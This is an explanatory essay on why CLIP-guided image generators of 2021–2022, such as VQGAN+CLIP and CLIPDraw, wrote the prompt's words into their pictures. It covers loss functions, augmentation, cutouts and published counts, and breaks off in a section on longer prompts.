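# Why CLIP-guided image generators of 2021 and 2022 wrote the prompt's words into their pictures

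## CLIP, guided image synthesis and the words in the pictures

Artists, hobbyists and researchers widely used CLIP-guided synthesis in 2021 and 2022 to make pictures from text. A program starts from noise or random marks, measures how well the picture fits a written prompt, changes the picture slightly to improve the fit, and repeats this a few hundred times. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021, measures the fit. The pictures often contained words from the prompt, whole or in pieces, although the prompt had not asked for any writing.

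One documented case comes from CLIPDraw, a program that draws with coloured curves on a white background. In *CLIPDraw*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) gave it the prompt "Yeti taking a selfie", and letters resembling "Yeti" appeared in the top-right corner of the drawing. They describe this as one of the program's "creative" ways of matching a prompt. They chose the examples in that part of the paper to display the behaviour, so the drawing shows that it happens but not how often.

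### How CLIP scores a picture against a sentence

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a string into an embedding of the same length. In the version that CLIPDraw uses, each embedding has 512 numbers. It is a point in a 512-dimensional space that pictures and sentences share, though it is better thought of as a direction.

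The two encoders learned to share that space through contrastive training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the web together with their accompanying text. Training compares every image in a large batch with every caption in it. It then adjusts both encoders so that the embedding of each image, such as a photograph captioned "Pepper the aussie pup", moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking an image's true caption out of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets.

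CLIP's training did not specify which features of an image the encoders should use to match it with its caption. Dog breeds and art styles help, and so does visible writing, since the caption of a shop front photograph may well repeat the name over the door. OpenAI lists reading text in images among the things CLIP learned to do, and calls it an exciting behaviour that standard image classifiers of the time did not show.

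"Closer" has an exact meaning here. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the sentence's vector. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. This single number doesn't record which parts of the picture raised it, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether a picture was a good drawing of a yeti or a mediocre one with the word "yeti" written in the corner.

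### What the program adjusts

CLIP can only score an existing picture, so CLIP-guided synthesis needs a second component that produces pictures from a set of adjustable numbers. Every step from those numbers to the score is differentiable, so a program can calculate whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the picture's match with the prompt. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly in the directions that improve the match, then repeats the calculation. This is gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, except that here both networks stay frozen and only the picture changes.

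In most of the 2021 systems, the second component was a pretrained image generator, and the adjustable numbers were its latent code. A generator is a network that turns a compact code into a picture. One code might give a beach, and a slightly different code might give the same beach with a darker sky. Most of these generators were GANs (generative adversarial networks), which are trained against another network that learns to distinguish their output from real photographs.

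VQGAN, the generator that became most popular for this purpose, represents an image as a grid in which each cell holds one entry from a learned codebook, a fixed set of image components (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020, *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). In VQGAN+CLIP, the optimizer changes the contents of that grid, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels. CLIPDraw has no trained generator. Its optimizer adjusts the positions, thicknesses and colours of curves, and a renderer turns these into pixels for CLIP to score.

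A diffusion model instead makes pictures by removing noise. Its trainers add random noise to real images in varying amounts and train a network to estimate the noise in each one. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate what to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats. Over many denoising steps, an image emerges that resembles the training images, usually without copying any one of them. A basic diffusion model doesn't take a prompt. In CLIP-guided diffusion, CLIP's gradient pushes the unfinished image toward a better match with the prompt at each denoising step. A text-conditioned diffusion model doesn't need this guidance because its network trained on images with captions and takes the prompt as a direct input.

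### From the first experiments to the generators of 2022

According to Charlie Snell's history of the scene, ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, the VQGAN paper appeared on 17 December 2020 and OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights less than three weeks later, on 5 January 2021. OpenAI presented CLIP as a classifier that could sort photographs into categories it had never specifically trained for. Within about a day, people outside the company found that it could also steer an image generator. Snell singles out two of them, Twitter users @advadnoun (Ryan Murdock) and @quasimondo (the artist Mario Klingemann).

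The underlying method was older than CLIP. In 2015 DeepDream produced psychedelic pictures by altering an image until it strongly activated chosen neurons in a classifier. As Frans and colleagues point out, it is hard to know what a given neuron's activation means. CLIP let people use a phrase as the target instead of a neuron. A couple of weeks after CLIP's release, Murdock published code for The Big Sleep, which used CLIP to search the latent codes of a GAN called BigGAN. The name alludes to both DeepDream and the film noir.

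VQGAN+CLIP followed in early April 2021. Snell credits the first experiments to Murdock and to Katherine Crowson, who posted as @RiversHaveWings. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which later documented the method, credits the idea to Crowson. It also acknowledges that Murdock had developed a very similar technique at the same time without releasing it, and that he declined an invitation to be a co-author. Crowson's public version was the one that spread, mostly through notebooks on Google Colab, a service that runs code on remote computers through a web browser. Users could type a phrase and get a picture some minutes later without training a model. Many of them did not think of themselves as programmers.

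CLIPDraw came out in June 2021. Over the rest of that year, people increasingly replaced the GAN with diffusion models, both in research papers and in notebooks. Disco Diffusion became the best known of these notebooks. The pictures became more detailed, but CLIP's score still guided their generation.

Websites soon offered VQGAN+CLIP through simpler interfaces. Crowson and colleagues name six, including NightCafe and Wombo Art, and put their combined uses at over 10 million. They give no breakdown by site, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. It counts uses of the method, and nobody knows how many of the resulting pictures contained writing.

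In 2022 most users moved to text-conditioned generators. OpenAI had described one, GLIDE, in December 2021; its DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 and Stable Diffusion in August. One attraction was speed. On the same type of graphics card, Crowson and colleagues measured 188 seconds per picture for VQGAN+CLIP and just under 10 for the small version of GLIDE that OpenAI had made public. Fidelity to the prompt was less clearly an advantage at first. In the same paper, human raters scored how well pictures fitted their prompts from 1 to 5, and VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6 against 3.3 for the better of two GLIDE variants. The comparison favors the older method to an unknown degree, because the paper's team chose the prompts and OpenAI had not given them access to the full-sized GLIDE. Still, it fits users' reports that the 2021 systems were slow and strange and followed the prompt very closely.

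### What counts as a written prompt word

This section covers legible or near-legible lettering that comes from the prompt but the user did not request. Pictures from these systems also contain other kinds of writing, which have other causes and are easy to confuse with this kind.

When the prompt is "a shop sign that reads BAKERY", the user wants letters in the picture, and the usual complaint is that they are misspelled. Prompts for things that normally have writing on them are harder to judge. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) shows pictures that VQGAN+CLIP generated for several prompts, including "stop sign" and "snickers". A picture of a stop sign would be worse without the word "STOP", and much the same is true of the chocolate bar and its name. "Peas", from the same set, is a cleaner test because peas have no writing on them,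 although their packets do.

Signatures and watermarks have a different cause. Many paintings in a generator's training images have a scrawl in the lower corner, and many stock photographs have an agency's name across the middle. A model that has learned what such images look like may add a similar scrawl or a faint logo. One way to distinguish these marks from written prompt words is to change the prompt. A pseudo-signature can appear whether the prompt is "a harbour at dawn" or "a bowl of plums", whereas written prompt words change with the prompt. The test isn't perfect, since a prompt that asks for an oil painting may make signatures more likely even though it doesn't contain their text.

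In a typographic attack, a person changes a model's judgment of an image by placing a written word in it. OpenAI's researchers coined the term in March 2021, a month before VQGAN+CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with suggesting research on these attacks. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that an attacker needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

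In the famous example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. Materzyńska and colleagues retell it with the word "iPad", and the story often circulates in that form, but The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, which reproduced OpenAI's photograph, has "iPod". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat", which ranked below "weasel", "remote control" and "hamster".

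Typographic attacks and written prompt words both occur because CLIP can count a written word as evidence for the thing it names. An attacker picks a word that contradicts the picture to make CLIP get the answer wrong. In CLIP-guided synthesis, by contrast, nobody picks a word to write. The letters agree with the prompt, and they get into the picture through hundreds of small adjustments that each raised the score.

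### Why would an optimizer write the name of the thing?

A user who types "Yeti taking a selfie" wants a picture of a yeti. The picture can also contain letters, even though the prompt doesn't mention lettering and the program has no instruction to draw any.

The pull toward those particular letters in the yeti drawing must come from CLIP, because CLIPDraw has no generator trained on images. Its curves start at random, and the optimizer moves them using only CLIP's score. In some other systems, the generator may also contribute. VQGAN, for example, learned from photographs, some of which contain signs and labels.

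Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned to treat a word and the object it names as interchangeable evidence because, in web images, text on products, signs and labels often appears right next to the thing it names. They did not test this hypothesis by training another CLIP on images without writing. It is plausible, and it agrees with the apple and the meerkat, but it only explains why letters would score well. A better yeti would score well too, and there was room for one on the canvas, so there must be some further reason why part of the drawing ended up as letters.

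## How the VQGAN+CLIP loop arrives at letters

### One iteration

A run of VQGAN+CLIP begins when CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which stays the target until the run ends. The program also needs a starting latent code. This is usually noise, but a user who wants to edit a photograph can start with the photograph instead.

The latent code is a grid of vectors. In each iteration, the program first replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry and decodes the result into a picture. The guide *VQGAN-CLIP Overview*, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, has users download a VQGAN with 16,384 codebook entries by default. That model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and each cell of its grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. A picture 512 pixels square is therefore a grid of 32 by 32 cells, enough room for a word a few cells high.

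CLIP doesn't score this picture whole. It scores cutouts, which are random crops resized to the 224 by 224 pixels that CLIP takes as input. Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, noticed the same few lines of code for making them in one notebook after another. For each crop, the code draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and sets the length of the side to

$$s=s_{\min}+r^{p}\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$$

The exponent $p$ is a setting called the cut power. At 1, every size is equally likely, and higher values make small crops more common. The code then places the square at a random position in the picture.

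Most versions also distort the cutouts, a step called augmentation. Crowson and colleagues flip them horizontally at random, rotate and stretch them, tilt them in perspective, shift their colours and add noise.

CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding for each distorted cutout. The program measures how far each embedding is from the prompt's and averages the distances. This average is the main part of the loss, the number that the optimizer is designed to reduce. Backpropagation then works backward from the loss through the image encoder, the distortions and the decoder to compute the gradient for the latent code. Rounding to the nearest codebook entry would block the gradient, because a slight change to the code usually leaves the nearest entry the same. The program therefore computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. The optimizer then adjusts the latent code, and the next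 iteration begins.

For their paper, Crowson and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each number to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.15 and 400 iterations. An earlier version of their method, which adjusted probabilities over codebook entries instead of the vectors themselves, was too slow for interactive use and tended to settle on particular entries early. Users also chose their own settings. Schölzel (2022), in *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis*, found that 500 steps mostly gave stable and appealing pictures.

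### What the loss measures

For a cutout's embedding $u$ and the prompt's embedding $v$, both scaled to length 1, the distance is

$$d(u,v)=2\arcsin^2\left(\frac{\|u-v\|}{2}\right)$$

Crowson and colleagues call the distance between the picture and the prompt the squared spherical distance. They don't write out the formula, but it appears in the public code, and a copy on Hugging Face matches that code operation by operation. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. The arcsine of half that length is $\theta/2$, and the distance comes to $\theta^2/2$, which is half the squared angle between the picture and the prompt, in radians.

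With $K$ cutouts and $N$ numbers $z_i$ in the latent code, the full loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(u_k,v)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty. It pulls the numbers in the latent code toward zero unless larger values improve the match enough to offset the penalty, and its weight $\alpha$ shrinks over the run. Crowson and colleagues added it because their pictures often contained patches of unwanted texture. The penalty depends only on the size of the numbers, not on whether the code decodes to fur or handwriting.

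In October 2021, a run of Crowson and colleagues' method on the hosting site Replicate, with 64 cutouts and the prompt "technicolor hyperspace", logged an initial loss of about 0.914. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees.

Suppose a half-finished picture of a yeti has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its prompt. One possible change makes the yeti's face clearer and raises the similarity to 0.35. Another leaves the face alone and turns some stray marks into the word "yeti", which also raises the similarity to 0.35. These similarities are invented, but the losses below follow from the program's formula. At 0.30 the angle is 1.266 radians and the loss is 0.80, and at 0.35 the angle is 1.213 radians and the loss is 0.74. Both changes therefore reduce the loss by the same amount, and the formula has no term that favors one over the other.

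Switching to another distance that depends only on the angle wouldn't help, because the loss would still fall by the same amount in both cases. With one minus the cosine similarity, for example, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.65.

By default, the loss also has no level at which a picture counts as good enough. The code on Hugging Face lets users set a stopping value for each prompt, and once the distance falls below that value, the prompt no longer affects the picture. The default value is minus infinity, so unless the user changes it, the program keeps adjusting the picture to match the prompt more closely until it runs out of iterations, even if the picture already shows a recognizable yeti.

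### Why the picture gets both the yeti and the word

Gradient descent doesn't have to choose between a better yeti and a written word, because it never compares the two as finished pictures. It only makes small changes to the picture it has. For small changes $\Delta x_j$ to the pixels, the gains approximately add up:

$$\Delta\cos(u,v)\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial\cos(u,v)}{\partial x_j}\,\Delta x_j$$

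In a single step, the optimizer can make marks in the middle of the canvas more like fur and marks in the corner more like a Y, because both changes add to the CLIP score. Which marks become letters probably depends on the random start, since a few strokes that already look a little like writing need only small changes to raise the score. This is an inference from how the algorithm works; nobody seems to have traced individual letters through a run to check it.

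CLIPDraw's pictures do show partial matches piling up in the same way even without any letters. For the prompt "a painting of a starry night sky", Frans and colleagues got a night sky in a painterly style, along with a painter and a canvas with swirls like Van Gogh's. For "Fast Food", they got hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, but also two joggers in a race. In a third run, shown in stages, star-shaped structures appeared first and later merged into a large spaceship, and more distinct stars and a figure like Darth Vader appeared near the end. The first two drawings come from the same hand-picked set as the yeti. Still, the pattern looks a lot like the yeti's, where the optimizer found one way to match the prompt and kept adding others wherever there was room. A written word is another way to match the prompt, and an easy one to add because it takes only a few strokes.

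### What the generator rules out

If CLIP's score were the only influence on the picture, the result would usually be much worse than a recognizable subject with words added. Many images that score highly look like nothing to a person. Researchers call these adversarial images. They contain patterns, often of fine noise, that a network scores as a strong match for something a person can't see in them. The 2021 systems had two ways to avoid such images. They used augmentation, and they relied on the generator prior, meaning the limits that a generator or drawing method sets on which images the optimizer can reach.

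Frans and colleagues compared several of these limits. CLIPDraw's strokes are Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on three to five control points. Each also has a thickness, colour and opacity. The comparison used 256 curves, which together have roughly 3,000 to 4,000 adjustable numbers. The team ran the same prompts with three alternatives: adjusting the pixels directly, searching BigGAN's latent codes, as The Big Sleep did, and using curves without augmentation. Each method ran for 250 steps.

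Direct pixel optimization adjusted 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, with the same augmentation as CLIPDraw. It produced interesting textures but no coherent arrangement of shapes and colours. BigGAN produced detailed images but failed on prompts too far from anything it could make. CLIPDraw's curves produced varied, recognizable drawings, as long as the program augmented them. For this comparison, unlike in the rest of the paper, the team did not select images to illustrate a behaviour.

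A generator prior can therefore keep out a lot of noise and still allow writing. Curves can't easily produce the fine pixel patterns of a typical adversarial image, but they can form letters, which are made of strokes. VQGAN's codebook can presumably produce passable letters too, because its training photographs include signs. The number of strokes may matter more than their type. With 16 strokes, CLIPDraw's Eiffel Tower is a few straight lines, which leaves little for a caption. With more strokes, background details begin to appear. Words could appear in the same way, but this is a guess, because Frans and colleagues did not count letters for each method or stroke count.

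### Why letters survive the distortions

Without augmentation, CLIPDraw produced drawings that scored high but looked like nonsense. Ganz and Elad later measured this in *CLIPAG* (2023). They had ChatGPT write 100 prompts modelled on CLIPDraw's own and made a drawing for each. They then used two other CLIP models to identify which of the 100 prompts each drawing came from, a task where guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

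They also replaced the CLIP model that guides the drawing with CLIPAG, a version of CLIP that they had fine-tuned to resist adversarial noise. During fine-tuning, a program searched for the small change to each training image that most weakened its match with its caption, then adjusted the image encoder so that the altered image would match the caption anyway. The changes averaged about one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

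| Model guiding CLIPDraw | Augmentation | Prompt identified by the ConvNext CLIP | Prompt identified by the ViT-H/14 CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentation, drawings that scored well with the standard CLIP model were barely recognizable to two other CLIP models, because the optimizer had exploited quirks of one network. With augmentation, the other models could recognize something in the drawings too, though not necessarily a picture of the right object. Other CLIP models also learned from captioned web images and probably also score images higher for containing matching text, so a drawing with its subject's name in it could do well on this test.

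Augmentation works against fine noise because a pattern that exploits the network at one position and scale will usually stop working when the program shifts, tilts or resizes it. When the program averages the gradient over dozens of views, changes that help in only one view mostly cancel out, while changes that help in nearly all of them accumulate. Crowson and colleagues give the same reasoning for their augmentations. They argue that most high-level features of an image survive them, so averaging makes each update less noisy.

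Letters should survive augmentation too. A word remains legible when it is slightly tilted, enlarged or recoloured, and web photographs show signs from many angles. The handwritten "iPod" label on the apple fooled CLIP in an ordinary photograph, without anyone tuning its pixels. So augmentation probably removes the easiest way to raise the score, which is adding noise, and leaves the next easiest, which is writing words. This is an inference, since none of these papers tested it directly by running the same prompts with and without augmentation and counting the legible words.

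Horizontal flips, one of the distortions, should work against letters, because a flipped yeti still looks like a yeti but the flipped word "yeti" is mirror writing. If CLIP reads mirror writing poorly, a word will raise the score less in flipped cutouts, and the optimizer should be less likely to produce it. Crowson and colleagues list flips among their augmentations but do not discuss written words, so it isn't clear how much difference the flips made.

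### Do cutouts encourage repeated words?

Some of these pictures contain the same word several times, as CLIPDraw's drawing for "Hashtag" does. Cutouts may explain this. The program compares every cutout with the whole prompt, even one that shows only a patch of sky. A word raises the scores of only the cutouts that show it, so a second copy elsewhere in the picture can raise the scores of others.

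The benefit of repeating a word depends on where the first copy is. Take a picture 512 pixels square, with cutouts whose widths are spread evenly between 224 and 512 pixels, and a word 150 pixels wide and 50 high. If the word is in the centre, about five in six cutouts contain all of it, and another copy would add little. If it is in a corner, 20 pixels from both edges, only about one in seven do, so another copy, or at least a fragment, would still improve most cutouts. On this account, repetition should be more common when the cutouts are small and the first word is off to one side.

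*CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes collages by moving and recolouring image patches chosen by an artist. CLIP scores nine overlapping regions of the collage separately, and each region can have its own prompt, such as "sky with sun" for one part of a landscape and "trees" for another. A tenth score covers the whole collage. With these prompts, adding a tree or the word "tree" to a region of sky does not raise that region's score. In VQGAN+CLIP it would, because CLIP scores every cutout against the whole prompt. The *CLIP-CLOP* paper does not discuss letters, so the comparison only illustrates the mechanism.

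Some evidence complicates the idea that scoring many cutouts makes words repeat. When Crowson and colleagues tested their augmentations one at a time, they found that affine distortions, which rotate, stretch and shift the cutouts, reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates. They were describing picture content in general rather than words, but the result suggests that scoring many views doesn't always lead to repetition. Words might also repeat without any cropping. The meerkat that CLIP classified as an iPod had "iPod" written on it eight times, and CLIP was given the whole picture. If extra copies of a word raise the score even for an uncropped image, optimization could produce them without cutouts. Counting repeated words in runs with small cutouts, large cutouts and none would help to settle this, but neither Crowson's nor Frans's paper reports such a count.

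### Optimizing without a generator

Later systems dropped the pretrained generator and optimized an image almost directly against CLIP. Letters had already appeared without a trained generator in CLIPDraw's yeti, and in at least one of the later systems they also appeared in pictures made from pixels.

Besides testing CLIPAG inside CLIPDraw, Ganz and Elad used it to adjust pixels without a generator. Their program picks the blurry 16 by 16 image that best matches the prompt from many random candidates and enlarges it to 224 by 224. It then changes the pixels for 1,000 steps, using random crops and other augmentations, with cosine similarity as the only loss. In the supplement, they report that the pictures sometimes contain words from the caption. One for "a vibrant fiesta with dancing, music, and traditional costumes" contains an attempt at "fiesta". Another, for a caption about a tower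 in a town with a clock on it, contains "town" and "tower".

CLIPAG comes closest to testing whether letters still appear when noise is suppressed. Its fine-tuning specifically weakened the noise exploits, and words still appeared. There is good reason to expect this, because writing a word changes many pixels by far more than the tiny changes used in the fine-tuning, so nothing in the training pushed the encoder to ignore writing. The training may even have strengthened the encoder's response to writing, since some of the captioned web images it used presumably contained matching text. But Ganz and Elad did not count the words or run the same prompts with the standard CLIP model, so we can't tell whether words appear more or less often with CLIPAG.

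The written words also make one of Ganz and Elad's main results harder to interpret. On 100 captions from the MS-COCO image collection, the generator-free pictures averaged 36.8 for similarity to their captions, compared with 33.4 for VQGAN+CLIP. Another CLIP model computed these scores, so some of that advantage could come from legible caption words. Ganz and Elad don't say how many of the 100 pictures contained any.

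A robust CLIP model didn't make augmentation unnecessary either. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes CLIPAG's results as often unrealistic and heavily dependent on scoring many augmented views. In the table above, CLIPAG's drawings also did much better with augmentation.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used ordinary CLIP models and changed how the program represents the image. Adjusting raw pixels produces noise partly because each pixel can change independently of its neighbours. Their program instead builds the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

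$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. The program enlarges all the layers to full size and adds them together, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range of brightness. Because the program optimizes all the layers at once, a change to a coarse layer can alter a broad area in one step, and the optimizer relies less on fine noise. The program runs for 100 steps. At each step, it makes 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image and averages the gradients from three CLIP models.

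In their comparison of the components, plain pixel optimization gave an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentation and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent image. Only the version that also had the layers gave a natural-looking picture. The method suppresses noise well enough to produce recognizable volcanoes and national flags without a trained generator.

Like CLIPDraw, Fort and Whitaker's system had no learned components except those from CLIP, and it evidently still produced writing. They added a negative prompt, "Optical Character Recognition", to stop CLIP from "spelling out the semantic content" of the picture. They used it for all their main sets of examples, so the published pictures can't show how often letters would appear without it.

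Barber, Henry and Haile take the same loop into engineering. In *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026), they optimize a grid that specifies how much material to place at each point of a tower, bridge or beam. CLIP scores the design as a greyscale picture, with CLIPDraw's random crops and perspective shifts. A physics simulator calculates how much the structure gives way under load, a quantity called compliance. With compliance $c$, a penalty $m$ for missing the target amount of material, and CLIP's score $v$, the loss is

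$$L=c+\beta_1 m-\beta_2 v$$

For the prompt "a stack of letters, dark black outline", the program produced a tower with supports that resemble letters, but the prompt specified letters. Barber and colleagues do not discuss unrequested words, so their paper doesn't show whether the problem occurs in structural design.

Unlike VQGAN+CLIP's loss, theirs includes a term that depends on what the marks do structurally as well as on how well they match the prompt. When the team optimized for CLIP's score alone, material floated in mid-air. The full program removes anything that carries no load before CLIP scores the design, so it would presumably remove a caption floating beside the tower. It wouldn't remove letters that help hold the tower up, as the stack of letters does.

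## Which prompts produced words, and how often

Most of the evidence on which prompts produced words comes from pictures that researchers chose to publish. Only one paper seems to have counted the pictures that contained words, and its prompts were quite unlike the ones people typed into the notebooks.

### The published examples

CLIPDraw put letters in other drawings besides the yeti, and Frans and colleagues describe a general tendency to write words. For "Third Eye", the program scattered shapes resembling "third" and "eye" across the picture, and for "Hashtag" it wrote the word many times. For "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", it drew a smiling face followed by something like "CLIPDRAW".

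OpenAI finished training CLIP before CLIPDraw existed, so none of the training captions could have been about the program. CLIP had little to associate with the name except its spelling, so writing out the name was probably the most direct way for the optimizer to match that part of the prompt.

This suggests that words appear when a prompt is hard to draw, but other abstract prompts in the same paper fit that explanation less well. "Happiness" produced smiling faces and fireworks, "Enlightenment" a monk-like figure, and "Self" a body with several heads. Frans and colleagues mention no lettering in any of them. "Translation" did produce characters that looked English and Japanese, but writing is a fair way to depict translation. Many abstract words are associated with familiar images that the optimizer can draw.

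VQGAN+CLIP also wrote letters for "peas", which are easy to draw. Materzyńska and colleagues show that it did the same for "time", "focus" and "police", each time alongside a depiction of the thing named. Police cars and uniforms often have "police" written on them, and *Time* magazine prints its name on every cover. If CLIP learned from photographs like these, "police" and "time" are more like the stop sign than the yeti. OpenAI has not published the training images, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

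### An archive of dream drawings

A less selective record comes from Dream Painter, an art installation that used CLIPDraw. Visitors to a 2022 computing conference described a dream aloud, software transcribed it, and CLIPDraw ran for 100 steps to produce an image, which a robot arm then drew. In *Explaining CLIP through Co-Creative Drawings and Interaction*, Guljajeva, Canet Solà and Clarke (2023) sorted the 51 drawings into four groups. Three contain drawings that show the prompt clearly, show part of it or don't match it. The fourth, which they call "text-to-text as image", contains drawings of text instead of figures.

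Guljajeva and colleagues don't report how many drawings fell into each group. A count of the text group would miss some lettering, because letters also appeared in drawings from the other groups. The Mona Lisa, one of the clear drawings, has text scrawled around the face, including several Ms and Ls. They suspect that CLIP learned to connect the Mona Lisa with posters and merchandise as well as with the original painting. A muddled drawing about AI and a boat, one of those that didn't match their prompts, contains faces, waves and unclear lettering.

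Guljajeva and colleagues describe two drawings from the text group in detail. The prompt "L'amour" produced what looks like many copies of the word "Love", which they treat as a related word that the prompt didn't contain. If they are right, the letters matched the prompt's meaning rather than its spelling. But visitors could speak French, which the installation translated, so CLIPDraw may have received "love" instead.

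For the other drawing, a visitor used the installation to send a loved one a message beginning "Hello darling". The drawing has large imitation hand lettering with a frilly border, like a gift card. Lettering arguably suits this prompt, since people usually write such messages down.

The drawing materials probably encouraged text too. This version of CLIPDraw could draw only black lines on a white background, which already look a bit like handwriting, and Guljajeva and colleagues say that frequent text should therefore be expected. They also point out that a black heart would mean something different from a red one, so writing the word may work better in a drawing about love. VQGAN+CLIP can use colour and usually starts from noise, so this archive is a poor guide to how often words appeared in VQGAN+CLIP's pictures.

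### A count with single-word prompts

Only Materzyńska and colleagues counted how often the prompt's text appeared in the pictures. They used a public version of VQGAN+CLIP to generate 1,000 pictures from real English words and 1,000 from strings of random letters, such as "vfnpcd" and "hcioo". The real words came from the held-out part of a list of 202,587 words, each three to ten letters long.

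They then ran the pictures through EasyOCR, an open-source program that finds and reads text in images. A picture counted as a hit if EasyOCR detected a word that covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

Materzyńska and colleagues plot the hit rates in a bar chart. In the text they give only the differences between ordinary CLIP and two modified versions, one trained to respond to spelling and the other to ignore it. Those differences still put limits on the rate for ordinary CLIP. The version trained to respond to spelling had a rate 25.43 percentage points above ordinary CLIP and 54.92 points above the version trained to ignore it. Ordinary CLIP was therefore 29.49 points above the version trained to ignore spelling. No rate can be below 0% or above 100%, so the rate $h$ for ordinary CLIP must satisfy

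$$29.49\%\le h\le 74.57\%$$

At least about 590 of the 2,000 pictures were therefore hits, assuming the published differences are in percentage points, which is the natural reading. The true rate may be near this minimum, because the paper also reports a rate "close to 0%" for images from a model trained to ignore spelling. It is not entirely clear which variant of that model the paper means.

Nonsense strings produced text more often than real words did. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest this may be because a nonsense string has no visual meaning. The optimizer can draw peas for "peas", but for "vfnpcd" there is little to draw except the letters. The same reasoning would explain why CLIPDraw wrote its own name.

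The overall rate therefore overstates how often real words produced lettering. The lower limit of 29% applies to all 2,000 pictures together, so the rate for real words alone could be well below it. For example, an overall rate of 30% could come from rates of 45% for nonsense strings and 15% for real words.

Some of the real words may also have been nearly as hard to draw as the nonsense. A random sample from a list of more than 200,000 words would contain many that rarely appear in image captions. The 20 real-word prompts that the paper illustrates are all common words, such as "quiet", "economics" and "homework", but Materzyńska and colleagues don't explain how they chose the full 1,000.

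### How easily a picture could count as a hit

Two letters in common is a loose requirement, and the paper doesn't specify whether the letters had to be in the same position. The prompt "peas" and the detected word "soap" share an S, an A and a P, but only the A is in the same position, so they would match only if position didn't matter.

To see how much this matters, suppose that EasyOCR reads $n$ random letters in a picture and that the prompt also has $n$ letters, all different. Each letter that EasyOCR reads has a probability $q$ of matching. If position doesn't matter, $q=n/26$, and if it does, $q=1/26$. The probability of at least two matches is

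$$1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

| Letters in each string | Chance of a match, position ignored | Chance of a match, same position required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 76% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 94% | 5.4% |

If position didn't matter, almost any long misreading would count as a hit for a long prompt. If a repeated letter can match only once, the first column falls somewhat, to about 21% for five letters, but chance matches remain a problem. Real English words would match by chance even more often than random strings, because many share common letters such as E and A.

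These figures apply only when EasyOCR has found a large "word" that isn't really there. If that was rare, the loose rule would produce few false hits. Materzyńska and colleagues looked at EasyOCR's readings and found them accurate, but did not report an error rate. They also report no control for chance matches, such as scoring each picture against another picture's prompt. Chance matches should favor real words, so they are unlikely to explain why nonsense strings produced more hits.

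The size requirement, by contrast, may make the count too low. A word three times as wide as it is high has to span about 55% of the picture's width to cover 10% of its area. The word in the earlier cutout example, 150 by 50 pixels in a picture 512 pixels square, covers less than 3%. Letters in a corner, like the yeti's, could easily be too small to count. So could the many copies in a picture like "Hashtag", since EasyOCR has to find a single word that is large enough.

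EasyOCR can also miss warped letters that a person would recognize. Its training images probably didn't look much like VQGAN's output, as Materzyńska and colleagues acknowledge. Their count is therefore best treated as an estimate of how often large, fairly legible lettering appeared. Pictures with any trace of the prompt's letters may have been more common.

### Did longer prompts produce fewer words?

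People who used VQGAN+CLIP usually wanted a picture of a scene and described it at some length. The dozen example prompts that Crowson and colleagues illustrate together range from two words ("effervescent hope") to 14 (a description of a dish of sweets). Users also added phrases to improve the picture. In AI Weirdness' *Generating images from an internet grab bag*, a prompt about a car on a desert road in Monument Valley gave a confusing scene with a background like bricks and "cars" that looked more like flip phones. With extra words that included "dramatic atmospheric" and "free desktop wallpaper", the prompt gave a clear aerial view of a red landscape.

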